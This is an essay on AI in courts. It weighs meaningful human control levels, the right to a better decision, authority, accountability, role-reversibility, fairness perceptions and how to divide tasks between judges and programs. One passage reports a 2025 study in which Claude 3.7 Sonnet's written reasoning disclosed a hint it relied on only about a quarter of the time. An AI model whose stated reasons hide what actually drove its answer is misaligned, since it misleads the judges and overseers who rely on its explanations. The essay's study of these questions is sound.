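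McMillan prefers to compare AI with a satnav, which gives directions while "the driver remains responsible". The comparison fits legal research quite well, because the judge decides which question she needs to answer, the program finds relevant cases, and she can read them to check whether they answer it. It fits sentencing recommendations badly. A driver chooses her own destination and can see a hazard before following directions into it, but a judge who asks for a recommended sentence is asking the program to propose the outcome itself.

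Artificial Lawyer supports the use of AI in legal work but objects that letting it steer a judge's thoughts is as bad as letting it decide the whole case. This goes too far, since lawyers try to steer judges every day, but they do it openly and each side can answer the other. The parties can't answer an AI summary that only the judge has seen. Courts could fix much of this by showing both parties the summary and letting them correct it before the judge relies on it. A tentative ruling already gives them that chance, if they hear about it in time to object.

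### Lessons from weapons and surgical robots

In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) take the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. In their view, human control serves three purposes: a person must catch the machine's errors, someone must remain answerable for what happens, and decisions about other people's rights must come from a moral agent rather than a machine.

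In war, they would normally have a person choose each target, with exceptions such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles. They learned from surgical robots that the same degree of autonomy can need different amounts of supervision. For example, a surgeon has to watch much more closely when a robot stitches soft tissue than when one cuts bone. For a court program, they would ask what task it performs, in which area of law, and by what technique. They propose four levels.

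| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Supports the work | Carries out the task and decides | Generally acceptable, and the preferred level for opaque programs |
| L1 | Recommends a decision | Approves it, or gives reasons for departing from it | Routine tasks, and the lowest level of control for cases about liberty or family life |
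| L2 | Issues a binding decision | Checks it if a party asks | Routine tasks, but not decisions about fundamental rights |
| L3 | Issues a final decision | Nothing | Only rights that people can give up, with everyone's informed consent |

People can give up some rights, such as a claim for money, so two companies could agree to let a machine make the final ruling on an unpaid invoice. A parent could not agree to this in a custody case. Lat's traffic court would be at L2 because a human judge would hear any appeal.

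The scheme improves on both analogies because it does not treat judging as a single task, but its details are less convincing. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the admissibility of evidence among routine matters that a program could handle at L1 or L2. Checking whether a document has the right stamp is routine, but deciding whether the jury may hear a confession can determine the outcome of a murder trial. In such cases, the level would have to depend on the area of law rather than the task.

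A more basic flaw in L1 is that, like the rule reported from Chinese courts, it requires reasons only from a judge who departs from the recommendation. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow L1 even where someone's freedom is at stake. A judge who had to give her own reasons either way would be more likely to do her job of catching errors in the recommendation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also borrow a warning from the debate over autonomous weapons. Such a weapon might reduce casualties in each battle and still make the world more dangerous, because governments that risk fewer soldiers may start more wars. Similarly, a program might apply existing law more evenly in each case while the law as a whole stopped keeping up with society. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought in 2021 that it would be a long time before AI could revise its own rules as moral views changed. Developers can retrain a program when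 views change, but then they, or whoever instructs them, decide when the law should change. That decision belongs to judges, who have to give public reasons for it, and to an elected parliament.

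## Must a judge be human even if a machine decides more accurately?

Suppose judges decided 80 of every 1,000 tenancy cases wrongly and a program decided only 20 wrongly. Nobody has such figures for real courts, but the example rules out any objection that depends on the machine making more mistakes. Anyone who still wanted a human judge would have to explain why having one is worth 60 more wrong rulings in every 1,000 cases.

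### The right to a better decision

The American law professor Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that people have no general right to a human decision, but do have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one that respects due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, calls this a right to a better decision. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026) describes how this argument answers the usual objections. A program may be biased, but its developers can correct it, and people are biased too. A program may treat a benefits claimant as a number, but so may an official, and a quick answer may respect the claimant's dignity more than a slow one. Each objection concerns a quality the decision should have, which either a person or a machine might provide.

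Huq adds that a program never entirely removes human judgement, because people chose what it should look for. Those who want a human decision therefore want a person to judge after the program has classified someone. Catherine Taylor's case suggests why. She was refused federal housing assistance in the United States because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake lasted until one conscientious person reviewed her file. Huq answers that repairing the program corrects all later files, rather than only the one a person reviews. That is a good reason to repair the program, but somebody has to notice the first mistake, and Taylor needed housing in the meantime.

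Eugene Volokh, of The Volokh Conspiracy, proposes a contest to test whether a program can write persuasive judicial opinions. The program and about ten average judges would write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would rate the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge, since that is who it would replace. Volokh argues that experts who are persuaded by an opinion have concluded that its result is correct, so persuasiveness is a higher standard than it may sound.

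To introduce AI judges, he would have a court first let the program draft opinions, then let it decide cases if judges kept finding the drafts persuasive enough to adopt. But judges may adopt drafts because the drafts are good or because they have stopped reading them, so the adoption rate has the same defect as the record of the official who signs 199 letters out of 200. The panel's verdict in the contest is better evidence, because its members have time to read and don't know which opinions to trust.

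### Authority

1. A ruling creates a duty, such as the tenant's duty to pay €900, even if the ruling is mistaken.
2. Only someone who holds public office can create such a duty in the name of the state.
3. A program cannot hold office.
4. Therefore a program's output is not a ruling, however accurate it is.

Accuracy is different from authority. A law professor who read a tenant's file might reach a better answer than the judge, but her letter to the tenant would have no legal force.

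But the second and third premises describe current law, which a parliament could change. A red traffic light already obliges drivers to stop without an order from a police officer. Germany's automated payment orders can become enforceable even though no official has assessed the claim. In both cases the state acts through a law that gives effect to a machine's output.

Defenders of the argument from authority can reply that a judge's office not only makes her rulings valid but also protects her from the government. She can rule against the government that appointed her, and a minister who dislikes her approach cannot change it overnight. A ministry that maintained a judging program could change how the program decides every pending case with a single update. A parliament could give control of the program to an independent body, but then the independence of that body's members would matter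 as much as a judge's does now. So the argument shows that a machine judge would need a clear legal basis and protection from the government, but not that a parliament would be wrong to provide them.

### Accountability

When a court takes away someone's home or liberty, somebody should have to explain the decision and face consequences if it was careless or corrupt. A program can't face consequences, so the argument is that a person must decide.

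Judges are held accountable for little at present. They are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, for example. If a program decided cases, the officials who run it could answer for its whole record, which auditors can examine far more closely than anyone examines a judge's. The auditors might find, for instance, that the program rules too often against tenants whose letters are handwritten.

Those officials would answer for the program's error rate, but the tenant wants someone to answer for his case. Telling him that the program is right 98 per cent of the time doesn't explain why he lost. A judge has to defend the particular ruling in writing, and a disciplinary body can remove her if she took a bribe to make it. This is an advantage only if she made the decision herself. A court that put her name on the program's rulings would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person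 who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

### Reasons that moved the decision

1. The court owes the losing party the reasons that in fact produced the ruling.
2. A human judge can give those reasons.
3. A program can give only a text that would justify the ruling, whatever produced it.
4. Therefore the court owes the losing party a human judge.

The first premise matters because a decision is hard to challenge when the explanation for it is false. If a judge disbelieves a tenant because of his clothes but writes about his bank statement, the tenant's lawyer will argue about the bank statement on appeal. The next badly dressed tenant also won't know that his clothes could count against him.

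In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) defends the third premise with a thought experiment. A Martian with a perfect knowledge of physics can work out exactly what a human judge would write from the position of every particle. A "syntax monster" can do the same from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose one of them, hired as a judge, orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian's honest answer would be that particles were arranged so that the court's printer would have produced this order, while the monster's would be that words like those in the order regularly follow certain other words.

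Tom wanted to know what justifies the order, and neither answer offers a justification. A judge who had misread the contract would at least offer one, though it would be bad. The monster's perfect accuracy doesn't make up for that lack. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody expects more than correlations from a forecast. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks any AI that works by finding correlations will fail as a judge in the same way, however advanced it becomes.

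One objection is that a judge's brain is also made of particles. A complete physical description of it would include no reasons, but we don't conclude that the judge has none. A statistical description of a program might likewise be true and still leave open whether something in the program weighs reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi avoids this problem for the monster by stipulating that it has only correlations to work from. His opponents dispute whether the same is true of real programs.

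Part of that dispute can be tested. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added hints to questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning disclosed their use. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model's written reasons were therefore a poor guide to its real ones. Later models may do better, and the same kind of test could show whether they do.

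### The judge who tosses a coin

Cox disputes the second premise, that human judges can give their real reasons. Her argument concerns normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. Judges have it when they know the facts but not which view of the law is right.

In her imaginary case, *Primo v. Turner*, an empty self-driving car is heading for a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into it and makes it swerve, and it hits a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. On one view of the law, Turner has a complete defence because she acted to save the public. On another, the defence fails when someone uses a person merely as a means of saving others. The judge finds the two views equally plausible, and each implies that ruling the other way would be an obvious and serious mistake.

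Cox thinks the judge may rationally toss a coin, but he cannot rationally say so in his opinion. Both views hold that this case is not a toss-up, so an opinion that reported the toss would be wrong on either view. He therefore tosses the coin and then writes the standard reasons for the side that won. He is conscientious and has nothing shameful to hide, yet his opinion leaves out what settled the case. Cox argues that much the same happens when the views are less evenly balanced and the judge uses a subtler method to choose between them. If she is right, human judges fail to give their real reasons in the hard cases where the losing party most wants them.

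Most cases are easier than this, and a judge who is sure of the rule can state her real reasons for applying it. Cox replies that even then her opinion doesn't show which general theory of judging she follows, because several theories would lead to the same result. That is a very high standard for an explanation. A tenant who must pay €900 wants to know why the court disbelieved him, and he doesn't need to know the judge's theory of law. The argument from reasons therefore still holds in ordinary cases, though it no longer gives human judges a clear advantage in the hardest ones.

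### Not knowing what "better" means

Cox then uses the same uncertainty against Huq and Coglianese. A right to a better decision is of little use if we don't know which decision would be better. Cox also shows that when developers build one view of the law into a program, it can be irrational to choose the view they think most likely to be right, even though that is the obvious choice.

To adapt one of her examples, suppose a lease lets the landlord evict anyone who pays late, and a dying tenant pays two days late. The developers think there is a 90 per cent chance that courts should simply apply the lease. If so, letting the tenant stay is a minor mistake that delays the landlord by a few weeks. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that courts must take hardship into account, in which case evicting him is a terrible mistake. Let the minor mistake count as 1 and the terrible one as 50.

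| Ruling | Chance of being wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evict the tenant | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Let him stay | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

A program that always follows the view more likely to be right would evict him, but a judge who has doubts about it and knows how much is at stake could reasonably let him stay.

The program could sometimes do this sum itself, but the sum needs a common scale for the two mistakes. People who disagree about the law may also disagree about whether one mistake is 50 times as bad as the other, or whether comparing them makes sense at all. Cox notes that some computer scientists now want machines that treat their own goals as uncertain, act cautiously and ask people questions. Such a machine might suit a court better, but it would bring people back into individual cases.

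Cox would replace the choice between human and machine with a question about how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. Learner drivers are told in advance not to swerve for squirrels, which makes sense because a driver has no time to think in the moment and swerving could put the car in a ditch. A court usually has time to think, so it has less need to settle thousands of future cases with one choice. Cox doesn't claim to know the right scope for courts, and it may well differ between parking fines and custody disputes.

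### Where the value choices go

A language model can argue for almost any view of the law, so nobody has to build a single view into it. Coan and Surden (2024) argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that this only moves the choice of view elsewhere, a principle they call the "law of conservation of judgment".

The Third Amendment to the US Constitution forbids quartering soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. Asked whether a state governor could move into someone's home, ChatGPT answered that the amendment does not prevent it, since a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered that the amendment covers any official whom the government forces on a homeowner. Judges have argued for centuries over whether to follow a law's wording, as ChatGPT did, or its purpose, as Claude did. Neither model mentioned that it was making this choice.

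Coan and Surden also had the models decide two famous cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. Without specific instructions, both models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to follow the Constitution's original meaning, both overturned the precedents. Both also changed their initial answers when the researchers gave them standard counterarguments. These were small tests of 2024 models, and newer ones may change their answers less easily. But even two models that never changed their answers could disagree about the governor, and someone would have to choose between them.

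To say that a program makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. In disputed cases, that depends on their approach to the law, so a different approach would give the program a different score.

Coan and Surden recommend AI for research and for testing a judge's reasoning, and think it may eventually help with routine constitutional questions. Moving a value choice from the judge to the program's instructions might even improve it, because a parliament could debate and publish the approach that the program must follow, whereas a judge's own approach may never face a vote. The danger is that a supplier or a court clerk will write the instructions and the parties will never see them.

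### Changing places

The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson wanted a defence of human judgement that would hold even if machines became more accurate. They call their defence role-reversibility.

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way.
2. A juror could one day stand trial before other jurors.
3. No court can put a program on trial or send it to prison.
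4. Therefore a program should not judge people.

The criminal jury is their main example. A juror who votes to convict a defendant knows that she could one day be in his place, and she has to judge him as an equal.

Often, however, the second premise is true only in theory. A well-paid judge who owns her home is very unlikely to face eviction or be charged with sleeping in a park. And the members of parliament who adopt a judging program are responsible for it and could be judged by it like anybody else.

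The best reply is that those members voted years ago, with no particular defendant in mind, and decide nobody's case. The thought "this could be me" matters most when the person thinking it is looking at the defendant and can still acquit him. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't need to show that this thought makes verdicts more accurate, because they value it as part of how equals govern themselves. Someone who doesn't share that ideal has little reason to accept 60 extra mistakes for it. The argument is strongest when a person faces prison. It hardly applies to a dispute between two companies, because no human judge can change places with a company.

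### The weight of condemning someone

In *Mercy*, a film released in January 2026, an AI judge gives a police officer accused of murdering his wife 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 per cent. If he fails, it will execute him. Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, thinks the score misrepresents what a verdict is. In her view, a machine can measure the amount of uncertainty, but jurors also have to consider what kind they have. Two jurors might both be 95 per cent sure of guilt, but one has a vague unease about a witness, while the other has noticed that the police never questioned the neighbour. The second doubt is a reason to discuss the evidence further, and perhaps to acquit.

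Chakravarti also argues on moral grounds that those who punish should feel the risk of hurting an innocent person and take responsibility for it. Jurors do, because they imagine themselves in the defendant's place and worry about being wrong. A program doesn't worry, so even if it reached the correct verdict, nobody would have borne the burden of condemning the defendant. She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the rule of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared that judging and punishing belonged to God.

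Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, says AI lacks judges' ability to empathise with people and their failings, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

An innocent defendant might reply that he would rather be acquitted by a program than convicted by 12 people who lose sleep over it. A program could also report that nobody had questioned the neighbour, so the difference between kinds of doubt does not strictly rule out using one. Whitman's history also partly supports the defendant. He suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort" by spreading responsibility among them. If so, the jury was designed partly to make condemning people easier to bear.

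Chakravarti's defenders could answer that a state which finds punishment effortless will probably punish more people, and for lesser offenses. That prediction is plausible, but a state could guard against it by limiting which crimes a program may try. The remaining objection is that people should have to inflict punishment themselves. I doubt that any error rate could refute that belief, and it has far more force in a murder trial than in a claim for unpaid rent.

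### The growth of the law

Courts change the law as they apply it, and those who change it should be people who can give public reasons for doing so. A machine's greater accuracy does not help settle who should make these changes, because a program can be accurate only where a correct answer already exists, and in a truly new case the court decides what the answer will be.

New cases also reveal doubts that nobody knew they had. Cox's driver follows the rule about squirrels until she meets a kangaroo and has to decide, for the first time, whether the rule covers all animals or only small ones. A driver can hope to avoid such surprises, but Cox suggests that courts may exist partly to confront them, and people who sue over something new are asking a court to do so.

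Volokh would in principle extend his argument to judges who develop the law. A program can propose a new rule and defend it well. A more modest plan would leave routine cases to the program and new questions to human judges on appeal, but a case like the snail in the ginger beer might never reach the human judges.

One remedy would be to send a random 5 per cent of cases to human judges from the start. At the error rates supposed here, that would be 50 cases in every 1,000 and would add about three wrong rulings, but judges would stay in practice and see ordinary disputes that nobody had labelled as important. People randomly assigned to the less accurate judge would face a higher risk of a wrong ruling, so they should at least have a quick and free appeal.

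### What people find fair

Lord Sumption also predicts, Scottish Legal News reports, that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human. Experiments give his prediction some support. In those by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, participants seemed to doubt the AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness more than its ability to understand the litigant. If so, some might change their minds about a program that made a quarter as many mistakes.

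Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) found that people recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster but trusted a human judge more. Their trust in the algorithm fell further when the case was emotionally complicated. In a survey by Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel (2023), people thought it fairer for a court to use algorithms to gather information than to analyse it or decide the case. All these participants were considering imaginary cases, and people who have waited two years for a real hearing, or have just lost one, might answer differently.

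A court is legitimate if it has the right to bind people, and a survey cannot establish that right. In the segregated American South, many white residents probably thought that all-white juries were fair, but their belief gave a Black defendant no reason to accept such a jury's verdict. Conversely, a court that protects an unpopular minority may strike most people as unfair while doing its job properly.

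Perceptions of fairness are also easy to manipulate. If hearings make an AI judge seem fairer, a ministry could hold hearings that have no effect on the AI's decisions, and the AI's fairness ratings might still rise. Advertising a bad system would not make it legitimate, even if people came to trust it. Governments still have a practical reason to study these ratings, because people are more willing to obey courts whose procedures they consider fair. A parliament could therefore sensibly delay a legitimate system that most people distrusted.

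### Dividing tasks instead of sharing them

Many people respond to these arguments with a compromise in which the machine helps and a judge decides, which is also roughly what most of the legal rules require. Shoppers often make a similar choice when they pick the middle of three versions of a product because it seems neither too basic nor too expensive, but a position isn't safer merely because it lies between two others.

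One reason for doubt is that people are poor monitors, as evidence from cockpits and clinics suggests. Their attention tends to fade most when they have other work to do at the same time, as judges do. They also find it hardest to spot mistakes in tasks they do badly themselves, and those are the tasks they are most likely to hand to a machine.

Another reason is that a promise of human review can lower the standard for the tool. Suppose a parliament would let a program decide rent cases alone only if it erred in no more than two cases in 100. A court might accept a drafting tool that errs in ten cases in 100, because a judge will check every draft. If she catches three of the ten mistakes and adds none of her own, seven wrong rulings remain, so the parties would have been better off with the program that worked alone. There would also have been no debate about whether to hand their cases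 to a machine.

The alternative is to assign each task entirely to the program or entirely to the judge. The program could calculate deadlines and interest, and anonymise finished judgments. The judge would hear the witnesses, decide whom to believe, choose the outcome and write the reasons. For work in between, such as summarising the evidence or drafting the ruling, the court would have to choose openly whether to leave the task to the judge or give it to the program, with a legal basis and the testing that independent operation requires. Vaccaro and colleagues' exploratory finding about divided tasks gives this approach some support.

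Judicial work is hard to divide neatly between judges and machines. A judge may discover what to ask a witness only while reading the documents, so a program that selects the documents also influences the questions. Dividing the work also loses some useful second opinions. In the Nairobi clinics, warnings from a language model seem to have reduced clinicians' mistakes, and the bail studies found little sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. Assistance can work, so banning all shared tasks would go too far.

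A court can keep some of the benefit by having the judge read the file and draft her ruling before a program checks for a missed document or a weak argument. This is similar to the sounding board that Coan and Surden recommend. The judge would save less time than if the program gave her a finished draft, and a court that bought the program to clear its backlog might not think it worth the money.
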